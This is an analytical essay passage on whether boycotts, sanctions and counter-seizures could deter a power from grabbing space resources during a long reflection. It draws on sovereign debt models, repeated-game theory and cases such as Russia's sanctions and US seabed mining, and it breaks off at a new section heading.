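Another kind of moral trade would be much harder to replace. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe "hybrid goods", which satisfy two sets of values with the same resources. For example, one group might care only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom. If each used half of the resources for its own purpose, each would get half of what it could possibly want. They could instead use all the resources to build societies that are both very blissful and very wise. If each group considers such a society 90% as good as one designed for it alone, each gets 90% of what it could possibly want.

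Now suppose the first group seizes some resources and the second stops cooperating. With 60% of the resources, the first group would get 60% of what it wants, down from 90%. It would have to seize more than 90% to come out ahead. Exclusion could therefore deter even a perfectly patient power whose values are linear in resources, although losing trade in goods could not.

| How good the shared use is for each group | What each gets by cooperating | Largest share whose seizure exclusion deters |
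|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than dividing the resources) | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% |

Hybrid goods are the best case for exclusion, but they may be rare. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that groups with linear values who don't discount the future would usually find them. If each group's best use of resources is very specific, a compromise could be almost worthless to both. Groups with bounded values should find compromise easier, but they would also be less tempted to seize resources. The groups would also have to trust each other to keep their promises about what to build in distant galaxies, and it would be difficult to verify that they had.

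A power may also care about what happens in places it does not own. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of a minority that cares about the welfare of digital beings. If the majority is indifferent, it might agree to treat digital beings well in return for little. An excluded power would lose the chance to make such bargains, and nothing it built at home could replace them. This loss would shrink as the power seized more. If it left the others a tenth of the universe, only that tenth would remain to bargain over.

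Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that groups with different values, such as people who mainly want to reduce suffering, can often expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything. Compromise looks particularly good in his comparison because the alternative is a fight that either side could lose. A power that seizes empty star systems risks less, so a compromise has to offer it more.

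Concern for distant places could make a power easier to punish in a more disturbing way. Defence dominance guarantees a power whatever it could produce alone, and so makes exclusion the harshest penalty available, only if that power doesn't care what others do within their own borders. If a rival threatened to mistreat huge numbers of animals, a power that hated cruelty to animals could end up worse off than if it were alone in the universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider such threats a grave danger. Even if rivals carried out only a few, the harm could outweigh much of the good in the future, and people with better values could lose most of their resources to extortion. Using such threats to protect a long reflection would defeat much of its purpose.

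Recognition is another benefit that a seizer could not produce for itself. The others could refuse to accept that it owned the systems it had seized, exclude it from their councils, and treat it as a thief indefinitely. Under defence dominance it could keep the systems anyway, so the refusal would have little practical effect. It might still matter to citizens who wanted to think well of their own society, or to leaders who wanted the respect of their equals. A power run by AI systems might want neither. Withholding recognition would be the easiest part of exclusion to keep up, because the others would lose almost nothing by doing it, but no one knows how much the violator would value recognition.

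### The debtor who saves

Economists have studied a similar problem in lending to governments. If a country stops repaying its foreign debts, no court can seize most of its property. In 1981, Jonathan Eaton and Mark Gersovitz proposed that countries repay because they want to be able to borrow again. A country whose harvests vary can borrow in bad years and repay in good ones, but if it defaults, lenders will exclude it from credit forever.

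Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff showed in *Sovereign Debt: Is to Forgive to Forget?* (1989) that the threat of never lending to a country again fails to prevent default if the country can still save. Suppose good and bad years alternate and the interest rate is 10%. Lenders give the country 10 in each bad year, and it repays 11 in each good year. One good year it defaults, and as a result no one will ever lend to it again. It puts 10 of the 11 it owed into a foreign bank. The next year the harvest is bad, and the country withdraws the deposit, now worth 11, to get through it.

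| | Good year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Country keeps repaying its lenders | pays 11 | receives 10 |
| Country defaults and saves | pays 10 | receives 11 |

The country is better off by 1 every year after it defaults. It still has steadier consumption, but it now earns the interest it used to pay.

The method works for other patterns of borrowing too. Let D be the most that the country will ever owe, and suppose it defaults when its debt reaches that level. From then on, it deals with the bank just as it would have dealt with its lenders, except that every year it keeps a fixed amount for itself, D × r/(1 + r), which is a year's interest on D paid in advance. Its bank balance always equals D minus what it would have owed, which is never negative, so the money never runs out. In the example, D is 11 and the country keeps 1 each year.

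Because real harvests are unpredictable, a bank account is not enough to replace lenders. Bulow and Rogoff therefore allow the country to buy contracts that it pays for in advance and that return more in bad years, as insurance does. With these contracts, it can again copy everything its lenders did for it and have something left over. Lenders can foresee this, so they never lend. Bulow and Rogoff concluded that a reputation for repaying cannot support such loans by itself, and that lenders need some other penalty, such as interfering with the country's trade.

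### A seizer that pays for its own isolation

A debtor that defaults uses the money it withheld to provide for itself what its lenders used to provide. A power that seizes space resources could similarly use them to build laboratories, factories and reserves that replace what its former partners provided.

In the earlier example, the power lost 2 a year from exclusion and gained 5 from the seized resources. If it could replace what it lost by spending 1 a year, perhaps on a larger research programme of its own, exclusion would leave it 1 a year worse off instead of 2.

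The resources needed for rebuilding might also be largely fixed, because a complete chip industry or a thorough programme of scientific research has to be designed only once, however many stars use the results. If replacing the others' help took 2% of the universe's resources, a power that owned half of the universe would have to use 4% of its own resources, and one that owned 90% would have to use about 2%. L would be very small in either case and would fall as the seizure grew.

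Even the debtor's original problem, an uncertain harvest, would be smaller for a power with many star systems. If disasters strike the systems independently and the systems are about equally productive, fluctuations in the power's total output, as a fraction of that output, are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of systems. For a power with 10,000 systems, these relative fluctuations would be a hundredth as large as for a power with one. Given enough time, it could cover losses in some systems with resources from others, and would not need to borrow.

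The debtor still needs a foreign bank that is willing to deal with it. Exclusion would work again if every bank refused its deposits and it had no way to store wealth at home. A seizer, by contrast, can replace lost cooperation with resources in its own territory, and it needs nobody's permission to use them. But resources cannot buy everything it might lose, such as a neighbour's respect or the good treatment of digital beings in that neighbour's territory.

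### Whether the replies to Bulow and Rogoff help

Kletzer and Wright (1998), in *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter*, objected that Bulow and Rogoff assumed the bank would keep its word. If no one can force the country to repay its debts, perhaps no one can force the bank to return the country's savings. Kletzer and Wright built a model in which nobody can commit to anything and found that lending can still survive.

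In their model, a country that fails to pay is cut off until it makes a payment large enough that the benefits of a fresh start go to its lender. Normal dealings then resume. Like the fine described earlier, this punishment is as severe as permanent exclusion, but it is more credible because the two sides never give up gains they could still share.

The country might try to escape by finding a new lender. To prevent this, the other lenders make it profitable for the country to cheat the newcomer, who foresees this and stays away. Kletzer and Wright call this "cheating the cheater" and mention that the Maghribi traders of the medieval Mediterranean did something similar. They also note that defaults in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries seldom ended a country's relationship with its lenders. The two sides usually renegotiated, and lenders made good profits overall.

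This reply would help against a seizer that hoped to replace its old partners with a new one. A neighbour tempted to share research with the seizer would have to worry about being cheated, since the seizer had already broken one agreement and the other powers could encourage it to break another. But Kletzer and Wright assume that the country receives a good that nobody can store, so it can protect itself against bad years only with someone else's help. Matter and energy are easy to store, and a seizer that relied on its own territory would not need a new partner.

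Future technology might weaken the reply as well. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that superintelligent AI could make contracts that no party can break. A bank or a neighbour could then bind itself to keep its promises to a defaulter, which is what Bulow and Rogoff assumed. Such contracts could also prevent the original violation, if the powers agreed to them before anyone was ready to seize resources.

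*Bubbles and Self-Enforcing Debt* (Hellwig and Lorenzoni, 2009) defends lending in a different way. It accepts that a defaulter loses only the ability to borrow and can go on saving, but shows that debts can still survive if the interest rate is low enough for borrowers to keep paying off old loans with new ones indefinitely.

In the harvest example, the gain from defaulting depends on the interest rate. At 10%, the country gains 1 a year by defaulting, because it earns interest instead of paying it. At 0%, it receives 10 in bad years and pays 10 in good years whether it deals with lenders or with a bank, so it gains nothing by defaulting. In a growing economy, the rate can be above zero, as long as it is low enough compared with growth for borrowers to keep rolling over their debts.

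Very patient powers might well face low interest rates, which could perhaps let them lend to each other without a court to enforce repayment but would not protect unclaimed stars. A low rate removes the reward for default because the defaulter's savings earn almost nothing, but a seized star keeps producing energy whatever the rate is. At zero interest, the debtor in the example would have no reason to default, but the seizer would still gain 5 a year from its new resources and lose only 2.

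## Whether the others would keep the boycott up

Even that loss of 2 a year depends on every other power refusing to deal with the seizer forever. But a boycott also hurts the powers that impose it, because they lose a partner, and the more that partner has seized, the more it may have to offer them. If a power considering a seizure expects the others to give in after a few years, or expects one of them to trade with it anyway, the threat of exclusion may not deter it.

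### Why anyone would carry out the punishment

A threat is credible only if those who make it would want to carry it out. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which punishing hurts the punisher more than the target. Suppose cooperation is worth 0.5 a round to each of two players. A player being punished gets 0, a loss of 0.5 a round, while the punisher gets −2, a loss of 2.5. The punisher will go through with this only if refusing would bring it a punishment about five times as long as the one it is supposed to impose. Enforcing that longer punishment requires a threat five times longer again, and after four steps the threatened punishment is more than 600 times as long as the first. This can't work for players who discount the future, because they give almost no weight to distant rounds, so a very long punishment is hardly worse for them than a fairly long one.

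Their proof for three or more players avoids this problem by rewarding punishers. Once the punishment is over, everyone moves to payoffs slightly below the original ones, with a small permanent bonus for each player except the violator. A player that refuses to punish becomes the next target and loses its bonus. Since the losses from punishing are temporary and the bonus is permanent, sufficiently patient players will take part.

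Suppose a power loses 1 a year for ten years by boycotting, and then gets a bonus of 0.2 a year forever. The bonus alone makes the boycott worthwhile if the power's discount rate is below about 1.8%.

But a permanent seizure calls for permanent exclusion, so the boycotters would keep bearing losses and never receive the bonus that comes after a boycott ends. The agreement would have to reward them every year while the boycott lasted. It could let them divide the violator's share of unclaimed space, but there might be too little left. If one of ten equal powers has already seized 30% of the resources, the other nine can divide only 70%. Each gets about 7.8%, less than the 10% it would have received if nobody had broken the agreement.

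Rewards for punishing violators also give powers a reason to accuse innocent neighbours. Benso (2025), in *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, studied this problem among players who see only what their neighbours do and pass messages along a network, as powers in distant star systems might. Benso proved that patient players can still sustain cooperation if removing any one player leaves the rest of the network connected. Otherwise, cooperation can fail, because a single power linking two groups could block or falsify news of a violation.

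### Letting the violator back in

The punishers may each be willing to do their part but still prefer, as a group, to call the punishment off. In the wait-or-seize game, each side gets 3 if both wait and 1 if both seize. Suppose A seizes once, and the agreement says that both must then seize forever. Both would get 3 a round instead of 1 if they agreed to go back to waiting. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that if players believe cooperation is possible, they won't give it up just because one of them once cheated. But if A expects to be forgiven, it has no reason not to cheat.

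Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if the players' plan never leads to a situation that both would like to exchange for another in the same plan. For patient players, a cooperative outcome passes this test if each player faces a punishment that leaves the violator worse off than under cooperation, however it responds, and the other player at least as well off as under cooperation.

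In the wait-or-seize game, A could do penance for seizing by waiting for one round while B seizes, which gives A 0 and B 5. Both then go back to waiting. B would not agree to skip the penance, because B gets 5 from it, rather than the 3 it would get if both waited. A will accept the penance if δ is at least 1/3, since refusing brings A only 1 and the same demand in the next round. The prospect of penance deters A from seizing if δ is at least 2/3.

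The economist Eric van Damme proved in *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989) that patient players can sustain every outcome the folk theorem allows, even if they can renegotiate, by using punishments from which the punisher profits. This disproved Farrell's conjecture that no cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma could survive renegotiation.

Cooperation is harder to sustain in other games. Farrell and Maskin found that when two firms agree to limit their output, each must get more than a ninth of the joint profit for the deal to last. When they agree on prices instead, each needs almost a third. A more lopsided deal fails because the firm with nearly all the profit would lose from any punishment strong enough to restrain its partner. In a variant of stone-paper-scissors, no cooperation survives. But this is unusual. Evans and Maskin (1989) proved in *Efficient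 Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* that almost every two-player game has an efficient equilibrium that passes the weaker test if the players are patient enough.

A simple boycott doesn't pass, because the boycotters do worse than they did under cooperation. A fine could pass, since it compensates them, but a power that keeps what it seized will agree only to a small one. If the seizer that gains 5 a year and loses 2 through exclusion offers the others 1 a year to readmit it, everyone does better than during the boycott. The seizer ends up 4 a year ahead instead of 3, so renegotiation makes the violation more profitable.

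Distrust might keep the boycott going. In *Reneging and Renegotiation*, the economist Matthew Rabin assumes that players doubt the promises of anyone who has already cheated, and shows that this distrust allows much more cooperation in some games. A seizer that offered yearly payments would have trouble convincing anyone that they would continue. But it could avoid this problem by paying in advance or offering trades in which both sides deliver at once.

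The agreement could also give every power a veto over readmission. Farrell and Maskin describe a model by Peter DeMarzo in which any player can insist on returning to the original plan, and in many two-player games this preserves every outcome that the folk theorem allows. But with more players, a veto would not stop a power from trading with the seizer on its own. Farrell and Maskin doubted that their test suited games with more than two players, because smaller groups could make separate deals.

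### When one power breaks ranks

Suppose there are six powers, and cooperation between any two of them is worth 0.4 a year to each. Every power then gets 2 a year from cooperating with the other five. One power seizes resources that bring it 5 a year, and the others boycott it. The seizer loses 2 a year and each boycotter loses 0.4.

Any boycotter that resumes dealings with the seizer gets its 0.4 back. Unless something deters them, all five will do so. To prevent this, they can threaten to also exclude anyone who deals with the seizer. A power that resumes dealings then gains the cooperation of the seizer and of every other power that has done the same, but loses the cooperation of the remaining boycotters.

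| Powers that have already broken ranks | What the next one gains | What the next one loses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0 |

No power wants to be the first or second to resume trade with the seizer, but once two have done so, the rest will follow. The seizer can therefore end the boycott by bribing two powers, paying the first slightly more than 1.2 a year and the second slightly more than 0.4. The total, slightly more than 1.6, is less than the 2 a year it loses through exclusion. It could probably stop paying once everyone was trading with it again, because no power would want to restart the boycott alone.

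The seizer may not even need to offer bribes. The first power would leave the boycott if the seized resources raised the value of dealing with the seizer from 0.4 to 1.7 a year.

Excluding the defectors also hurts the remaining powers. After two have defected, each of the other three loses 1.2 a year instead of 0.4, so they may not carry out this second threat either.

The boycott is much stronger if its members depend more on each other than on the seizer. If cooperation between any two boycotters were worth 1 a year to each, while dealing with the seizer was still worth 0.4, the first defector would lose 4 a year to gain 0.4. The seizer would have to pay it more than 3.6 a year, and a second defector more than 1.6. Together, these bribes would exceed the 5 a year the seizer gained from the seizure, although paying them briefly could still be worthwhile if the boycott then collapsed for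 good. Building close ties among themselves before any seizure would therefore make the powers' threat more credible, but they could not know in advance whom to leave out.

### How many powers an agreement can hold

Barrett (1994) studied how many countries can sustain an environmental treaty when no outsider can enforce it. He concluded that if many countries share a resource, such a treaty can do little better than no treaty.

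A text published by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, applies his first model to ten identical countries, each of which can reduce its pollution. Every country benefits from all the reductions but pays only for its own. Treaty members choose the reductions that are best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself.

| Members of the treaty | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
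|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 3,800 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 |
| 10 | 20,000 | |

If all ten countries have joined, any one of them can raise its payoff from 20,000 to 32,600 by leaving. Members keep leaving until only three remain. A fourth country would then get 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out. With three members, the treaty achieves only about 12% of the gain from full cooperation.

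The only penalty for leaving in this model is that the remaining members reduce their pollution by less. Barrett's second model repeats the game and allows harsher punishments, provided they are renegotiation-proof, meaning that the punishing countries would not gain by agreeing to call them off. Full cooperation is then sometimes possible, but usually among fewer countries when there is more to gain from cooperating. The FAO gives an example in which rich countries pay to protect wildlife in poor ones. The table shows how many rich countries can sustain full cooperation as conservation becomes more expensive, even if they barely discount the future.

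| Total gain from full cooperation (for 20 rich countries) | Most countries that can sustain it |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 71 |
| 1.7 | 23 |
| 124 | 7 |
| 1,823 | 3 |

When many countries take part, each is responsible for only a small part of the problem. If one stops contributing, the others are barely worse off, so it isn't credible that they would do much in response.

This is discouraging for a long reflection, because the powers would have a great deal to gain by cooperating and perhaps also by cheating. But Barrett's countries can punish a defector only by polluting more or conserving less, which harms all of them, while a boycott is easier to aim at the violator. A power that seized a large part of space would also do far more damage than one country among many that stopped reducing its pollution, so the others would have a stronger reason to respond.

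The result also depends on the details of the model. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021) assume in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* that members cooperate only partly, and find that a treaty can be large and grow over time. This is another reason for the powers to begin with a shallow agreement.

### What sanctions have achieved

*Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, by the economist Gary Hufbauer, summarises 224 attempts to use economic sanctions between 1914 and 2014. Most are taken from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, the study he wrote with Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Ann Elliott and Barbara Oegg. They count about a third of the attempts as successes, meaning that the governments imposing the sanctions achieved at least part of what they wanted and the sanctions contributed substantially. The amount of economic damage does not count.

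Success depends on what the sanctions are for.

| Goal of the sanctions, 1970–2014 | Successes | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 16 | 35 | 46% |
| Regime change or democratisation | 22 | 73 | 30% |
| Disrupting a military adventure | 0 | 10 | 0% |
| Weakening a country's military | 7 | 23 | 30% |
| Other major policy change | 8 | 20 | 40% |

Taking territory is most like a military adventure. Four out of ten attempts to disrupt military adventures succeeded in the 56 years up to 1970, but none of the ten attempts after 1970 did.

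Relations before the dispute also matter. Sanctions succeeded in 46% of cases between countries that had been on cordial terms, but in only 18% of cases between antagonists. Hufbauer attributes the difference to friends having more to lose, diplomatically as well as economically. This suggests that exclusion would work best among powers that were already cooperating closely, and worst against a rival that expected to be excluded sooner or later.

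Other researchers think the reported success rate is far too high. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined an earlier version of the same database, which listed 115 cases and 40 successes. He accepted only five of the successes. In 18 of the others, he found that direct or indirect force had settled the dispute. In eight, he saw no evidence that the target had made the concessions demanded. Six were not really economic sanctions, and three were unclear. By his count, sanctions succeeded in five of 115 cases, or about 4%.

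Elliott replied in the journal *International Security*, and Pape defended his count in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. Hufbauer and his colleagues ask whether sanctions helped, while Pape asks whether they can work alone. Pape's question is more relevant to powers that can't conquer one another, because they couldn't turn to force if sanctions fell short. He also explains why targets hold out. Nationalism makes people willing to suffer for what they see as their country's interests, modern governments can find substitutes for lost imports, and rulers can shift the hardship onto their opponents.

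Later research has not settled the matter. *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports a consensus that conventional sanctions bring about some meaningful change in behaviour about 40% of the time, though that is an easier standard to meet than giving back a province.

All these figures probably understate the effect of threats, because a threat that works leaves no sanctions to count. Hufbauer notes that the threat of sanctions alone persuaded South Korea and Taiwan to stop pursuing nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Suppose 100 governments are tempted to seize something, and the threat of sanctions stops 70 of them. The other 30 go ahead, and sanctions persuade three of them to give back what they seized. A list of imposed sanctions would show a success rate of 10%, although the threat had prevented most of the seizures. For this reason, a newer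 database called Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions also records threats. It contains over 1,400 cases from 1945 to 2005. But no database can include governments that never openly considered a seizure because they knew sanctions would follow.

The powers in a long reflection would mainly need to deter seizures rather than reverse them, so the low success rates of imposed sanctions are weaker evidence against a boycott than they seem. But those rates still matter for deterrence, because a government that has seen sanctions fail has less reason to fear them.

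The United Nations embargo on Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in 1990 was the nearest thing to a universal boycott of a state that had seized territory. Hufbauer calls its coverage unprecedented and participation almost universal. That December, he and Schott told the US Congress that the embargo would probably force Iraq out of Kuwait, but that this could take one to two years. An American-led coalition attacked in January 1991, before their prediction could be tested.

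### Russia and Ukraine

Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and supported separatists in the east of the country. The United States and the European Union restricted Russia's access to loans and to technology for difficult oil fields. According to Hufbauer, the allies struggled to agree because sanctions did much more harm to Europe than to the United States, and the measures they settled on were too weak to stop Russia from supporting the separatists. Later that year he graded the sanctions a marginal failure, but noted that Russia had so far not tried to take all of Ukraine.

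When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the response was much harsher. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves and cut several large banks off from SWIFT, the main messaging system for international payments. Trade in goods between Russia and the European Union fell by about three quarters between 2021 and 2024.

Sanctions damaged Russia's economy less than many expected. In April 2022, the International Monetary Fund forecast that the economy would shrink by 8.5% that year. It shrank by 1% to 2%, then grew by about 4% in both 2023 and 2024 before slowing sharply in 2025. These figures may understate the damage, because military spending produced much of the growth without making Russians better off, and Russia might have grown faster if it had kept its old partners. But the loss was evidently too small to make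 the Russian government withdraw from Ukraine, and at the end of 2025 Russia still held about a fifth of the country.

Russia replaced much of its lost trade by trading more with countries that had not joined the sanctions. Its trade with China rose from about $147 billion in 2021 to about $240 billion in 2023. India bought very little Russian oil before the invasion, but by 2024 Russia supplied more than a third of its crude imports, often at a discount. As in the six-power example, the powers that kept trading with the violator got better terms than before.

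The United States has sometimes closed such gaps. A reply published with Hufbauer's essay describes how the US Treasury made European and Asian companies choose between doing business with Iran and access to American financial markets. Many left Iran because the United States could take away much more than Iran could offer. The same threat is harder to use against a large economy. In August 2025, the United States put an extra 25% tariff on Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil, but it did not impose a similar tariff on China, which was buying more.

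The comparison with space has limits. China and India had never promised to punish Russia, whereas the powers in a long reflection could all agree to a boycott in advance. Russia also sold something its customers could not easily buy elsewhere at the same price. A power that seized extra stars might not become a much more attractive trading partner unless it used them for something valuable, such as research.

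On the other hand, Russia took territory in Ukraine by force, lost large numbers of soldiers, had to keep fighting to hold it, and probably became poorer as a result. If a government will accept both war and sanctions for a modest amount of land, a boycott alone may not stop one that could take far more in space without fighting.

### Mining the deep seabed

A dispute over the ocean floor is closer to space in one respect, because nobody owns the resources yet. Parts of the deep Pacific floor are covered with nodules, potato-sized lumps rich in metals such as nickel and cobalt. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, minerals outside national waters are the common heritage of mankind, and a company needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority to mine them.

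The United States never joined the convention. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under a 1980 American law for mining in international waters. In *A Vancouver Company's Role in the Race to Mine the Seabed*, James (2026) criticises the policy for letting companies bypass the United Nations' protections.

The Canadian firm The Metals Company applied to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) for an exploration licence and a commercial mining permit that year. NOAA has since certified the exploration application, an important step towards a licence. In November 2026, the company said it expected a decision on both by mid-December. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that the company's shares rose 13% that morning, which suggests investors were not very worried that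 other countries would make the mining unprofitable. Other companies are taking the same route, including Deep Sea Minerals Corp., which cleared an earlier stage in June, according to Schuler's *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (2026).

Several governments, including China's, have objected that the policy violates international law. In July 2025, the Seabed Authority's council asked for an inquiry into whether companies that hold its contracts were breaking their obligations. But no major economy seems to have stopped trading with the United States over the issue. A more immediate obstacle is domestic. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) announces a lawsuit that the center and a Hawaiian conservation group filed in September. They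 argue that NOAA broke the 1980 law by keeping the relevant documents from the public.

The mild response is understandable, since a country that stopped trading with the United States would lose far more than its share of the nodules is worth. A threat to punish every violation equally, as in Abreu's penal codes, is hard to believe when the violation is small and the violator is one of the world's largest customers. Other countries could choose a narrower penalty, such as refusing to buy the metals, but this would hurt the mining company much more than the American government.

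The case is weaker evidence about space than it first appears, because the United States never promised to follow the convention's mining rules. The others might react more strongly to a power that broke its own word. They would also have more at stake, since a few thousand star systems could change the balance of power in a way that a few nodules can't.

The others might have much less time to respond, however, if a power launched probes towards other stars. It might give no notice, and a boycott could not bring the probes back once they had left. By contrast, other governments had known about the American policy for about 20 months by December 2026, and commercial mining under it had still not begun. Anyone can read the mining applications, and the ships have to return to port, where officials could still stop the cargo.

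## How much can be seized before others respond

If one power broke the agreement and sent probes to other stars, nobody could call them back, but the other powers could launch their own and claim what is left. This threat is more credible than a boycott because the powers that carry it out gain resources, while boycotters lose a trading partner. Whether it deters anyone depends on how much the first mover can seize before the others respond.

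### What a head start is worth

Suppose a power's machines in space build more machines, so that its holdings double every d years while unclaimed resources remain. The first mover works alone for τ years, the time the others take to notice and start. After that, all the powers grow at the same rate, so they divide the rest in proportion to their capacity. Suppose also that the agreed division would have matched each power's capacity at the start, so the first mover gets a share s if it waits.

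By the time the others start, the first mover's capacity has doubled τ/d times. From then on, the ratio of its holdings to theirs stays at 2^(τ/d) × s to 1 − s. Unless it has already taken everything, it ends up with

f = s × 2^(τ/d) / (s × 2^(τ/d) + 1 − s).

By the share condition, exclusion deters a very patient power only if L is at least 1 − s/f, which now becomes

**L ≥ (1 − s)(1 − 2^(−τ/d)).**

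If two powers start out equal and the second needs a year to respond, the first mover's advantage depends on how fast holdings double. If holdings double every month, the first mover gets 12 doublings ahead and ends up with 99.98% of the resources. Exclusion then has to reduce its output by half to deter it. If holdings double every 20 years, it ends up with only 50.9%, and a 1.7% loss from exclusion is enough. Even the United States might lose that much without trade.

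| Doublings before the other power starts, τ/d | Share from seizing, f | Smallest L that deters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50.9% | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 15% |
| 1 | 67% | 25% |
| 3 | 89% | 44% |
| 12 | 99.98% | 50% |

National economies have recently doubled about every 30 years. In his Forethought essay, Davidson estimates that factories and machines would double about once a year soon after AI can do all human work, and might eventually double in weeks. If holdings doubled yearly, the second power would have to respond within about six weeks to keep the first mover's share below 52%. If they doubled every two weeks, the second power would have less than two days.

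Rivals can't reliably judge how late their response is by how much has already been taken. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for turning Mercury into solar collectors, the machines dig up 99% of the material in the last four years of the 31-year project. After 27 years, a rival would see a planet 99% intact but would have almost no chance of catching up with the same technology.

Any head start makes f larger than s, so matching alone can't quite deter a very patient power that values resources linearly. But when f is close to s, a small additional loss is enough to deter it. If a race would waste more than 1.7% of the resources, the power with the 20-year doubling time would rather wait, even if nobody boycotted it. A power that sincerely wanted to know what to do with the stars would also lose by cutting the reflection short.

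Matching does little to deter a leader that expects the others to catch up. If it has 60% of the world's capacity now but expects only 25% from waiting, it would still get 60% even if the others responded instantly, so it would want an open race.

### Noticing a seizure

Some violations would go on quietly for years. A power might mine more asteroids than it had agreed to, for example, and describe the extra machines as repairs. Suppose it gains G every year until the others notice, after τ years, and then gets p forever. Waiting is at least as good if

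(1 − δ^τ)G ≤ δ^τ(c − p), or δ^τ ≥ G/(G + c − p).

If the others take τ years to respond, the power collects gains throughout that time, and the later penalty counts for less. With c = 10, p = 8 and G = 6, the power keeps its promise at discount rates up to 33% if the others respond after one year, 2.9% if they take ten years and 0.29% if they take a hundred.

Sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation despite this kind of delay. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) extends the folk theorem to players who learn of each other's moves after random delays. *Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013) extends it to fixed delays that differ between pairs of players.

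When the gain g is permanent, the condition becomes g ≤ δ^τ(c − p). For a patient power with a discount rate of 0.1% a year, a ten-year delay weakens the penalty by only about 1%. But g grows during those ten years, and greater patience does not reverse that growth. If two powers start with equal holdings and only one doubles its holdings every year, that power's share rises from 50% to 99.9% by the end of the delay.

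Other powers may also be unsure whether a violation has occurred. In *Test-then-Punish*, Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) study players who agree to choose their actions at random with certain probabilities. Each player sees what the others did but not the probabilities they used, so a player who cheats by changing the probabilities can be detected only statistically. The players therefore keep testing whether the record fits the agreement, and they switch to permanent punishment once the evidence against someone is strong enough. Sports authorities similarly track an athlete's blood measurements over time to detect doping.

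Capitaine and colleagues prove that this can approximately sustain cooperation if δ^τ is high enough, where τ is the longest average time that a significant violation goes unnoticed. In the wait-or-seize game, δ^τ must be at least 0.5 if there are no false alarms, and about 0.54 if there is a 5% chance that the players ever punish someone innocent. If detection takes 100 rounds on average, δ must be at least 0.994.

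False alarms become harder to control as the number of powers grows. To keep the total risk at 5% among ten powers, the test for each one can have only a 0.5% chance of ever flagging it wrongly, so the others need more evidence before they act. The test that provides this guarantee is designed for cheats whose behaviour never changes. Capitaine and colleagues have a second test, which checks the record in separate blocks and works for any pattern of cheating, but it does not limit the number of false alarms over the whole game. If the powers ran a yearly test with a one-in-a-thousand chance of error, they would almost certainly have a false alarm within 10,000 years. If a false alarm set off a race for the stars, they couldn't reverse it as they could a boycott.

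Very small violations escape both tests. This does no harm in the paper, because a player who departs slightly from the agreement gains only a little. But in space, a power could gain a galaxy by secretly launching a single replicator, and Armstrong and Sandberg considered replicators that weigh only 30 grams.

### Two million light years away

Distance delays a response even when nobody hides anything. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes a hypothetical trade between Earl, on Earth, and Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl agrees to make hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible, and Andy agrees to run digital copies of Earl. From Earth, a computer running copies of Earl may look just like one running hedonium. Even if Earl could tell them apart, he would learn that Andy had cheated about two million years late, after making hedonium all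 that time for nothing. Andy's other trading partners might take even longer to find out.

Suppose each side spends 1 a year on the deal and gets back something it values at 3. If Andy cheats, he saves 1 a year for two million years and then loses 2 a year. He will keep his word only if his discount rate is below about 0.00005%. At a rate of 0.001%, a loss two million years away counts about two billionths as much as the same loss today.

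Forethought concludes that any intergalactic system that depends on punishing wrongdoers afterwards is doomed. Nearby galaxies might each prefer to strengthen their own defences and leave the punishment to someone else. It recommends sending an AI enforcer with every probe. The conclusion is about right for seizure, because the territory is taken before others learn of it, but a little too strong for trade, where extremely patient partners who could check on each other might still cooperate.

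How much could one of two equal powers in different star systems gain from the delay alone? Suppose they are a distance D apart and their probes travel at the same speed, v. The second power launches only when light from the first launch reaches it, after D/c years, where c here is the speed of light. The first power's probes have then covered vD/c. A very distant star is nearer to the second power than to the first by D × cos θ, where θ is the star's angle from the line that runs from the first power through the second. So the first mover arrives first wherever cos θ is below v/c. Since cos θ is spread evenly between −1 and 1 over the whole sky, its share of distant stars is

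f = (1 + v/c)/2.

The first mover's share does not depend on the distance between the powers. At a tenth of light speed, the first mover gets 55%, and exclusion deters it if L is at least 9%. At half of light speed, it gets 75%, and L must be at least 33% to deter it. Near light speed, it gets almost everything. The formula ignores the expansion of the universe. Powers that still share a solar system would learn of a seizure within hours, so the threat to match it is probably most effective before anyone leaves.

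### Could the first mover take nearly everything?

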